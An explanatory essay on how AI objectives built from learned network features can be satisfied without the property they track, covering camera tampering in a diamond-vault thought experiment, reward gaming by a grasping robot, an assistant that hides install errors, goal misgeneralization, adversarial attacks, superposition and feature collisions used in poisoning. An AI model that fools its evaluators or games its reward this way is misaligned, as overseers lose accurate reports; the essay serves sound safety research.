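# Inputs That Activate a Learned Goal Feature Without the Property It Tracked

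## Goals about the world and goals about a network's features

An AI system usually pursues a goal through a score, a number that a computer can calculate and that is higher for better outcomes. The score can refer to the world itself, such as whether a cup is on a particular shelf, or to what a neural network computes from its observations, such as how strongly it responds to a camera image as showing a cup on that shelf. Designers usually care about the cup but build the score from the network's response, because a computer can only access the shelf through sensors and the processing that follows.

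The difference hardly matters in ordinary situations, because training favours networks whose responses match the facts on the training data. It starts to matter when a planner or a training process searches for states with high scores, because the search can find a state where the response is strong but the cup is still on the floor.

AI safety researchers have long discussed versions of this problem. A formal example in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that can directly alter its own observations, and defines the agent's utility on a variable in the environment that the agent has to infer. In the wiki article *environmental goals*, an operator wants one apricot on a plate, and an observer presses a reward button on seeing it there. This works while a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed, but stops working once the agent can put a screen in front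 of the observer's camera. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. The same paper lists a separate worry about "abstract rewards", because a reward for something like tidiness needs a learned concept of tidiness, and neural networks are vulnerable to inputs that fool their learned concepts.

### From a state to a score

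Four steps lead from the world to a score of this kind. The state s is everything that is true of the environment at a moment, including facts that no sensor records. The observation o(s) is what the sensors deliver, such as one camera frame. An encoder, written φ, is the part of a network that turns the observation into a list of numbers, the representation φ(o(s)). A readout g then turns that list into one number. The whole objective is

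g(φ(o(s))).

A goal about the world has a shorter formula, R(s), with no terms for a camera or a network. Theoretical work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) normally uses some version of R(s), often with the agent's actions as another input, but engineers who train robots from video mostly cannot use it.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents a video model with a version for controlling robots. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in its new place. An encoder turns the photograph into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. A second network predicts how the camera image would be represented after a candidate sequence of arm movements, and a planner looks for the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. So g is the negative of this distance, and its definition doesn't refer to the cup. In tests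 in two laboratories, the arm still picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials.

Most of the arguments about such objectives concern single features of the representation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature", including individual neurons and nodes in a circuit. Here, a feature is a direction in the representation, meaning a list of weights v such that the weighted sum v·φ(o(s)) varies systematically with some property of the input. That sum is the feature's activation. When an objective rewards the activation of a particular feature, that feature is the goal feature. In the simplest case, the readout g is the weighted sum itself.

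What does a high activation mean? *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a feature for furriness as its example. A large activation means that the network represents the input as strongly involving furriness, which is a different thing from there being a lot of fur. A definition that Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, take over from the philosophy of science leaves the same gap. On that definition a part of a network represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the part the concept plays in the output. Both conditions can hold for a feature that also activates on other things. (The coffins in the title are an example of other things.)

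### Tracking and false activation

Call the fact that the designer cares about the intended property, and write P(s) = 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. Write f(s) = 1 when the goal feature's activation exceeds some threshold. The feature tracks the property on a training distribution μ, to within an error ε, if

Pr[f(s) ≠ P(s)] ≤ ε for states s drawn from μ.

The clause about μ matters most. An error of one in a thousand is good by most standards, but it is an average over the states supplied in training. It doesn't limit errors in states that μ never produces, and nothing keeps a search for high scores among the states that μ produces often.

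A false activation is a state s in which the goal feature is active (f(s) = 1) but the intended property is absent (P(s) = 0).

### The diamond and the picture

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system searches over action sequences, predicts what the camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

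A smaller version of the vault has four states, determined by whether a diamond is in the vault (D) and whether a picture of a diamond is in front of the camera (C). The goal feature is active when D or C is true. C was false in every training case, so the feature always agreed with D. Suppose an active feature adds 10 points, obtaining the diamond subtracts 5, and placing the picture subtracts 1.

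| State | Seen in training | Feature "D or C" | Cost | Net score, goal is the feature | Net score, goal is D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | yes | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond only | yes | on | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Picture only | no | on | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Both | no | on | 6 | 4 | 4 |

An optimizer of the feature places the picture and leaves the vault empty, while an optimizer of D gets the diamond. The value of 10 points is arbitrary, but the result does not depend on it much. The feature's optimizer places the picture at any value above 1. At values between 1 and 5, the optimizer of D would do nothing, because getting the diamond would lose more points than it gained.

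Only one row of the table shows a false activation. The state with both objects is just as new, but the feature's value is correct there, so novelty alone does not cause the error.

Training also met its own standard. Four on-or-off rules over these states agree with D on the two training cases, and two of the four are active for the picture alone. The proportions get worse with more untested facts. If training never included, for example, a picture, a mirror or a glass replica, there are seven new states without a diamond, and only one in 128 of the rules that fit the training data is inactive in all seven. Networks do not learn rules at random, and a preference for simple rules may well favour D. But that preference would have to come from the network and the training method, because all of these rules fit the training data equally well.

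The optimizer ends up with the picture because three conditions hold. A false activation exists, the system can reach it through a sequence of actions that its search covers, and the search ranks it above the alternatives that have the property, because it scores higher or carries a smaller penalty. If any one of these conditions fails, the feature works well as a goal. If the feature were exactly D, no false activation would exist. If the camera were behind locked glass, the picture would still be a false activation, but no plan could bring it about. If the picture carried a penalty of 7, its net score would be 3 and the optimizer would fetch the diamond.

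That last protection is weaker than it looks, because real features activate to different degrees rather than being simply on or off. A large, bright picture might activate the feature 1.5 times as strongly as the real diamond does. The picture would then earn 15 points, and even after subtracting 7 it would net 8, compared with 5 for the diamond.

In the example, the optimizer's objective is defined to be the feature. The example therefore doesn't show whether an agent that has learned to care about diamonds would count the picture as a success.

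### The feature may have tracked another property all along

People use similar words for failures that need different fixes. In goal misgeneralization, a system receives correct feedback throughout training and keeps its skills in a new setting, but uses them there to pursue an unintended goal (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so moving right always led to the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the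 training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can go wrong if distinguishing levels are rare enough. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and do substantially worse than it could at the true one. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training, total reward lies between 0 and 1, and training only guarantees a result within ε of the best possible average. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, that agent satisfies the guarantee. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely it is to do so.

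The CoinRun agent actually reaches the right-hand end of the level, whereas the picture in the vault gets its score by resembling a diamond.

### The sensor may not show the difference

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. The algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices and used it to train the robot. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper in the camera's line of sight, where it seemed to be holding the object without touching it, and the evaluators approved.

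If two states produce the same observation, so that o(s₁) = o(s₂), then g(φ(o(s₁))) = g(φ(o(s₂))) for every encoder φ and every readout g. A larger network or more careful judges would not help. The gripper clips may not have been quite that uninformative, because a very attentive viewer might have found some hint of depth in them. To fix the problem, OpenAI's researchers changed the observation by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distance.

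*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of training on human judgments when the judges have only partial observations. If each state always produces the same observation, standard training rewards whatever looks best given the judges' beliefs about the underlying state. In the paper's example, a software assistant fails to install a program and discards the error messages. The user sees no errors, assumes the installation succeeded, and prefers this outcome to a failure that the assistant reports.

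However, the one-line argument covers only scores that depend on that observation alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor in their vault example also receives the planned actions as input, and that it must represent the tampering in some form to predict the doctored video correctly. A score with access to this information could distinguish states that look the same on camera. They also consider adding cameras but decline to rely on this, since a sufficiently capable search might find a way to fool all of them.

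### The network may misread an observation that contains the answer

In the remaining case, the sensor works correctly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model (a network that scores behaviour and is used to train another system) received frames from the robot's camera and scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. The frames show which drawer is open, so a better network could have scored the same images correctly.

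The error can come from either the encoder or the readout. The encoder may give both scenes nearly the same representation, called a feature collision, and then no readout can recover the difference. Or the representations may differ, but the readout doesn't use the difference or uses it incorrectly. To distinguish these cases, researchers can freeze the encoder and train a new readout to tell the drawers apart. If it succeeds on new images, the representation contained the needed information. Errors may also come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions, and one feature's activation can interfere with another's.

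The vault can fail in either way, depending on the picture. A flawless picture that fills the frame gives the camera the same image as a real diamond, so no encoder of that image could tell them apart. If the picture has a visible border, the image contains the evidence that it is a picture, but the network misses it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering, which changes how the facts of the task relate to the reward function's input, from visiting states that the reward function scores wrongly anyway. Both pictures are tampering in this sense. The upper drawer is a wrongly scored state, because the robot left the camera alone and opened a real drawer.

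A misreading is harder to distinguish cleanly from goal misgeneralization. The reward model may have wrongly detected "the middle drawer is open", or it may have correctly detected "a drawer is open", which it had tracked all along. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to Jerry Fodor's work in 1984. If both dogs and badly lit foxes cause a certain mental state, the state could mean "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "dog or fox" and be right every time. The entry reports no agreed answer about how to choose between these readings.

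A designer can define a false activation without naming what else the feature tracks, because they choose the intended property, and the middle drawer is either open or shut. To repair the feature, it helps to know whether some other property that people can name predicts its activation in new states. Langosco and colleagues investigated this for their agent, and further tests favoured "move right" over "move to the wall" as its goal. A designer who knows such a property knows which training cases to add, but if the false activations share nothing except their effect on the network, the designer has to search for them.

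## How an input can activate a feature whose usual cause is absent

A designer who has to search for false activations can optimize the input directly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the usual procedure. It keeps the network's weights fixed, calculates how the activation f(x) of one unit would change with each pixel of an image x, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

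x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η is the step size. After enough repetitions, the image settles near a local maximum of f.

An image optimized to activate a feature can do so without containing the feature's usual cause. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that uses the video encoder V-JEPA 2 to predict brain responses, including that of the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. An optimized image raised this predicted response about four times as much as a portrait photograph did.

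The images don't always resemble the property. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), optimizing an image only for its match with a concept's direction often produces fine-grained patterns like those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. When the researchers also applied random transformations to the image after each step, they got pictures with exaggerated features of the concept, such as a boat or a pool table. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-chosen constraints can bias the result, but finding out what a feature normally responds to requires some constraint. The unconstrained images are also informative for a designer who plans to use the feature as a goal, because a search for high scores has no built-in preference for natural-looking inputs.

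A pixel optimizer has more freedom than a robot, which can only produce images by arranging real things in front of its camera. Optimized images therefore prove that false activations exist, but not that a robot could cause them.

### Interference between features

One explanation for these inputs starts from the fact that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that reads scores for 1,000 classes from a representation with 512 dimensions. At most 512 directions in such a space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap, which makes this a case of superposition.

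Suppose the representation h = φ(o(s)) is a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each multiplied by a strength aᵢ. The strength is zero when the corresponding property is absent. To read feature j, the network takes the weighted sum of h along vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own strength, aⱼ. The rest is interference, which is the sum of the other features' strengths, each multiplied by the overlap of its direction with vⱼ. If the directions are at right angles, every overlap is zero and the reading is exact. A false activation occurs when aⱼ is zero but the interference exceeds the threshold.

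The smallest interesting case has five features in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart. Suppose the features stand for a diamond, a ladder, a violin, an umbrella and a clock, with the ladder and the violin on either side of the diamond. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so the diamond's overlap is 0.309 with the ladder and the violin, and −0.809 with the umbrella and the clock, which are 144 degrees away. Suppose also that every object present has strength 1 and that the diamond feature counts as active above 0.5.

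| Objects present | Reading of the diamond feature | Active? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1.000 | yes | yes |
| Ladder | 0.309 | no | yes |
| Ladder and violin | 0.618 | yes | no |
| Diamond and clock | 0.191 | no | no |
| Diamond, ladder and violin | 1.618 | yes | yes |

A ladder and a violin together activate the diamond feature, though neither does alone. Their directions happen to be next to the diamond's, even though nothing about the objects resembles a diamond.

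This error may have little effect on training. If each object appears independently in 1% of scenes, a ladder and a violin occur without any of the other three objects in about one scene in 10,000. Scenes where an umbrella or a clock hides a real diamond bring the feature's total error rate to about three in 10,000. The feature therefore tracks diamonds very well in training, but a search that can move ladders and violins can put them together deliberately.

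Whether the search would also fetch the diamond depends on what the score measures. If it measures only whether the feature is active, the ladder and the violin already give the full score, and fetching the diamond would take effort without raising it. If the score is the feature's activation value, the diamond still adds 1, so an optimizer would leave it out only when the effort of getting it outweighs that gain.

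Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix the table's false activation, but a ladder and a violin at strength 1.2 would still activate the feature, with a reading of 0.742, and a faint diamond at strength 0.6 would be missed. Networks make a similar compromise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ReLU, a common network component, replaces negative values with zero, and that subtracting a constant beforehand also removes small positive interference. This works well when few features are active at once. In a large network, however, many small contributions can add up. A hundred features, each with an overlap of 0.1 and a strength of 0.1, contribute 0.01 each and 1 in total, as much as the real property at full strength.

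The formula assumes that every feature is a direction, but networks represent some things in other ways. For example, Shi and colleagues describe representations of days and months that form circles in two dimensions.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation in small networks where they could calculate everything. Each input contained a group of numbers for each of k classes, and the correct label was the class whose numbers had the largest sum. A linear encoder compressed the input to m numbers, where m was less than k. This bottleneck forced the classes to share dimensions. A linear decoder then turned the m numbers into k class scores, and the trained networks were right more than 95% of the time. The researchers could recompute the correct label after any change to the input, so they could tell whether the change had fooled the network or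 altered the correct answer.

Suppose an attacker wants class t to outscore the correct class s. Let W be the encoder's matrix and let w_t and w_s be the directions along which the decoder reads the two classes. A change δ to the input moves the representation by Wδ, and therefore changes the lead of t over s by (w_t − w_s)·Wδ. Among all changes of the same length, the one that increases the lead most is proportional to

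Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Each input number therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s, even if it is evidence for an unrelated class.

The researchers then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. The resulting attacks closely matched the change the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0.00. In the largest of these networks, an attack that used only the network's scores, without gradients, reached 0.55, still well above the result for random directions. This result matters because many planners also search without gradients.

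The same calculation works for a single goal feature, whose reading rises fastest when the input changes in proportion to Wᵀvⱼ. In the five-object example, with one input number for each object, this change raises the diamond's number by 1 and each neighbour's by 0.309, and lowers the umbrella's and the clock's by 0.809 each. Even when a search is free to add real diamonds, only 40% of the gain comes from the diamond itself, and the other 60% is interference.

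When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular. Without the overlaps, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. When the bottleneck was fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

The experiments also suggest why an attack made for one network often works on another. Training tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere least, so strong correlations in the data push separately trained networks toward the same arrangement. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input numbers were independent, 33% when the researchers linked them in pairs, and 98% when correlations spanned all the classes. If this carries over to larger systems, a second encoder trained on the same data would be a poor check on the first, because it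 may have the same false activations.

### From the small network to image classifiers

In real classifiers, many layers separate the pixels from the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a bottleneck just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other classes. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the bottleneck widened from 20 to 100 dimensions.

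Even without a built-in bottleneck, weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, can reduce the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. As stronger weight decay cut this number from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

In a control experiment, widening the CIFAR-10 bottleneck from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Because robustness to blur, noise and other common image damage also improved, Stevinson and colleagues take the small gain under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But the wider bottleneck also removed most of the overlap among the final class directions, and this hardly protected the classifiers, whereas in the small network it had removed the attacks entirely. The remaining weakness may come from overlaps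 in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or from something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In the first of their three supporting experiments, small networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features were active, which changed how many features each network packed into a dimension. Networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, but vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as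 well as their number.

In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis reversed the intervention by training the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. The resulting networks had fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compare in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

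The third used ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a few learned directions, and these made smaller errors on the more robust classifiers. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated about 351 of the learned directions in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary images, as one would expect if attacks work by combining many small contributions.

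This indirect measure is the weak point. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread across the learned directions. By this measure, adversarial training often increased the number of features. The count rose by as much as 100% on two-class tasks and fell by as much as 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. They argue that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while a network without it has to give some up.

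So the evidence is strong for small networks and much weaker for large ones. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view in their survey, concluding that controlled examples connect shared directions to vulnerability but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. The decisive test would be to change superposition directly in a real model, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they have no way to do.

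### Causes that do not depend on shared directions

Another explanation concerns the training data. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that do predict the correct class but that tiny changes can destroy or imitate. They called these non-robust features. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use such patterns, although people don't notice them. The best-known evidence comes from a training set that looks completely mislabelled. The researchers altered each image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then used that class as the label. A new network trained on these images still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the small alterations must have contained useful information about the classes.

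Suppose photographs of diamonds share a faint pixel pattern and the diamond feature responds to it. An attacker can then activate the feature by adding the pattern to a photograph of an empty vault. There is no diamond, but the feature has correctly detected the pattern it tracked all along. The case resembles that of the CoinRun agent, which had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, except that people can't easily see or name the pixel pattern.

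These two explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations in the mislabelled images were interfering combinations of useful features, and that this is why training on them helped. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or brittle depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class. The distinction still matters for repairs, because a wider representation might reduce interference but would not train a network to ignore a pattern that predicts the label.

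A third cause is that ReLU networks become extremely confident far from their training data, as Hein and colleagues proved, also in 2019. This would happen even if a network had perfectly separate features and clean data. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where every class score has the form cα + d, with c and d constant for each class. Unless the leading scores have exactly the same slope c, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, whether or not it has anything to do with the class.

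When a goal feature is read directly from such a network, a positive slope is enough for its activation to eventually pass any threshold. An optimizer gains more the further it moves the input.

The theorem requires inputs far outside the training range, which a camera may not be able to produce because pixel values have a maximum. It applies more directly to objectives whose inputs have no natural limit, such as the measured speed of a simulated robot. Encoders that rescale their representations to a fixed length also prevent unlimited activations, since a weighted sum of a fixed-length vector's entries has a maximum, but inputs that lack the tracked property can still reach that maximum.

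### What adversarial training of encoders changes

Adversarial training is the most studied defence. For each training image, it searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. A common limit on the change is 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel can move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

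Adversarial training works, though not completely. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right on 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of images attacked within the 8/255 limit. So for more than 18% of the test images, changes that people would hardly notice turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Robust models were also less accurate on ordinary images than standard models with the same architecture, by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the benchmark.

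A goal feature is more likely to come from a general-purpose encoder than from a classifier with a few fixed outputs. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested encoders of this kind as the visual part of LLaVA, a language model that describes images and answers questions about them. The standard choice is CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The table gives average scores on ordinary images and under the study's strongest attack at 8/255. The caption score measures similarity to captions written by people, and the question score is the percentage of correct answers.

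| Encoder and training | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Standard CLIP, language part trained on attacks | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Robust encoder, language part trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The robust encoder, which its developers trained adversarially on a very large set of images with text, kept nearly all of the standard encoder's performance on ordinary images and recovered a good part of the performance lost to the attack. The second row shows that it matters which part of the system is trained on attacked images. With the standard encoder, training the later parts this way made the results worse, possibly because the encoder had already lost or distorted the information that the language model needs.

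Malik and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and those of its original. It was 0.53 with standard CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder after the full adversarial training. This is the study's most relevant result for a goal feature, because it shows that small changes to the pixels no longer move the robust encoder's representation very far. But even the best system in the table lost about half of its caption score under attack.

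Adversarially fine-tuning an existing CLIP model gives weaker results than those of the robust encoders in the table. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average accuracy over 14 datasets of 56.07% on ordinary images and 33.62% under attack, even though the attacker could change each colour value by only one step in 255. The encoders in the table were trained adversarially from the start and on a much larger scale, which suggests that it is harder to make a model robust after pretraining.

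The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult but unaltered natural images and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary version in most cases. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models fool other models more often than those made with ordinary models, so a publicly available robust encoder could help someone attack a different system.

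For an objective of the form g(φ(o(s))), the main difficulty with adversarial training is that it covers only small changes to the image. It makes an encoder steadier in a small neighbourhood around each training image, which can help against an attacker who adds faint noise to the camera signal, including attacks on the image-text similarity scores that some robots use as rewards. But a planner that controls a robot is not limited to such small changes. Placing a picture of a diamond in front of the vault's camera, or bringing in a ladder and a violin, changes a large part of the image by far more than 8 steps in 255.

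## Different states with the same internal representation

Some large changes to an image hardly change a network's representation of it, so two very different scenes can have nearly the same representation. This is called a feature collision. It is the opposite of the weakness that adversarial training addresses, where small changes to an image change its representation a lot.

Here x denotes the input o(s). Two different inputs x and x′ have an exact collision if φ(x) = φ(x′), and an approximate collision if the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is at most a small number δ. How small δ has to be depends on the readout. If the score is a weighted sum with weights v, the scores of x and x′ differ by at most δ times the length of v.

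The term "feature collision" was already in use in research on data poisoning. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack in which someone imperceptibly alters a training image until its representation is close to that of a chosen target image. A network trained on the altered image then misclassifies the target. *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) dropped the requirement that the altered image still look like the original, and most later work on collisions uses this broader meaning.

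### Directions that an encoder ignores

The simplest example is a linear encoder that receives three numbers and keeps two:

(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₁ + x₂, x₃).

The encoder maps both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0). Suppose x₁ stands for a diamond in the vault, x₂ for a glass replica and x₃ for a lamp that is on. The representation (1, 0) shows that the vault contains one diamond-shaped object and that the lamp is off, but not whether the diamond is real. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0) to the input leaves the representation unchanged. The vectors that can be added without changing the representation make up the null space of the encoder's matrix. If a linear encoder maps d numbers to m numbers, with m smaller than d, its null space contains at least d − m linearly independent vectors.

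Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, examined 19 image networks and found that between 30% and 100% of the weight matrices in each had ignored directions. These matter most in the first layer, because its inputs are the pixels. An ignored direction in a later layer produces a collision only if some image causes exactly the right change in the layer before it. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, starts by turning each patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours (768 numbers) into 192 numbers, so it ignores 576 directions in every patch. Four of the 19 networks had no ignored directions in the first layer.

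Most encoders are nonlinear, so the directions they ignore vary from one input to another. A small change e to an input x changes the representation by about Je, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the m outputs with respect to the d inputs. As Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, the number of independent directions that have almost no effect is d − r, where r is the rank of J. For example, suppose the encoder keeps x₁² + x₂² instead of x₁ + x₂. At (1, 0, 0) it locally ignores changes in x₂, and at (0, 1, 0) it locally ignores changes in x₁. A long straight step in the ignored direction would change the representation, but moving along the circle from one point to the other would not, so the diamond and the replica again have the same representation.

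Networks with ReLUs have whole regions of inputs that produce the same internal representation. A ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so changing one negative value into another has no effect on anything after it. If a layer receives d numbers and k of its units are active, another input with the same output must satisfy k equations and keep the inactive units inactive. When k is smaller than d, this generally leaves a region with at least d − k dimensions. Li and colleagues point out that more training data can change the size of these regions but generally cannot remove them, because they come from the ReLU itself.

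They also looked for such regions in trained networks. In a network that recognized handwritten digits with 96.6% accuracy, they started from an image of another digit and found five versions whose activations in the first hidden layer nearly matched those of a 7. The network classified all 2,000 random mixtures of these images as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0, although the mixtures clearly weren't 7s. In a harder test, they could only combine patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they found images that a standard photo classifier labelled as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80.

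### When a collision does harm

Much of an encoder's job is to discard detail. A robot putting a cup on a shelf benefits from an encoder that gives nearly the same representation in morning and evening light. If x₁ stood for a diamond on the left of the vault and x₂ for a diamond on the right, the linear encoder above would work very well for the goal of having a diamond.

A collision does harm only when the two states differ in the intended property, so that

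φ(o(s)) = φ(o(s′)) but P(s) ≠ P(s′).

If a real diamond and a replica produce the same internal representation, the goal feature has the same value in both states and must be wrong about one of them. Either it is active for the replica, which is a false activation, or it is inactive for the real diamond. A designer can choose between these errors by moving the threshold but cannot avoid both. The number of directions an encoder ignores doesn't measure how unsafe a goal based on it would be, since nearly all of those directions may concern shadows and camera noise.

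### Equal representations and equal scores

If two inputs have the same representation at some layer, everything the network computes from that layer is also the same. A new readout from that layer can't separate them, however much data it is trained on. To separate them, the designer has to change the encoder, read from an earlier layer or add another source of information.

Equal scores are a much weaker condition than equal representations, and almost every score can come from many different inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while a score is one number. To first order, the score changes only along its gradient, so small steps in the 150,527 directions perpendicular to the gradient don't change it. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes an algorithm that repeatedly takes such steps from one photograph toward another. It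 ends at an image that looks nearly identical to the second photograph, while the network's confidence stays close to its value for the first.

Interference also differs from a collision, because it can give two states equal scores without giving them equal representations. In the earlier example with five objects in two dimensions, let the diamond's direction be the first axis.

| Scene | Representation | Reading of the diamond feature |
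|---|---|---|
| Faint diamond, strength 0.618 | (0.618, 0) | 0.618 |
| Ladder alone, strength 2 | (0.618, 1.902) | 0.618 |
| Ladder and violin, strength 1 each | (0.618, 0) | 0.618 |

All three scenes activate the diamond feature, because its threshold is 0.5. In the second scene, interference makes the reading wrong, but a readout that also used the second number could tell the ladder from the faint diamond. In the third scene, interference produces an exact collision, so no readout of these two numbers can tell the two states apart.

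Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the gap between scores and representations in a full-size image classifier. They built a network that can run backward, so its complete representation determines the image exactly. The classifier computes its 1,000 class scores from only part of this representation. Its error rate on photographs was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%.

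The researchers then combined the class scores of one image with the unused part of another image's representation and ran the network backward. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. They could give almost any picture almost any set of scores, a failure they call excessive invariance. Gradient descent produced approximately the same result in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the problem also occurs in networks that are not reversible.

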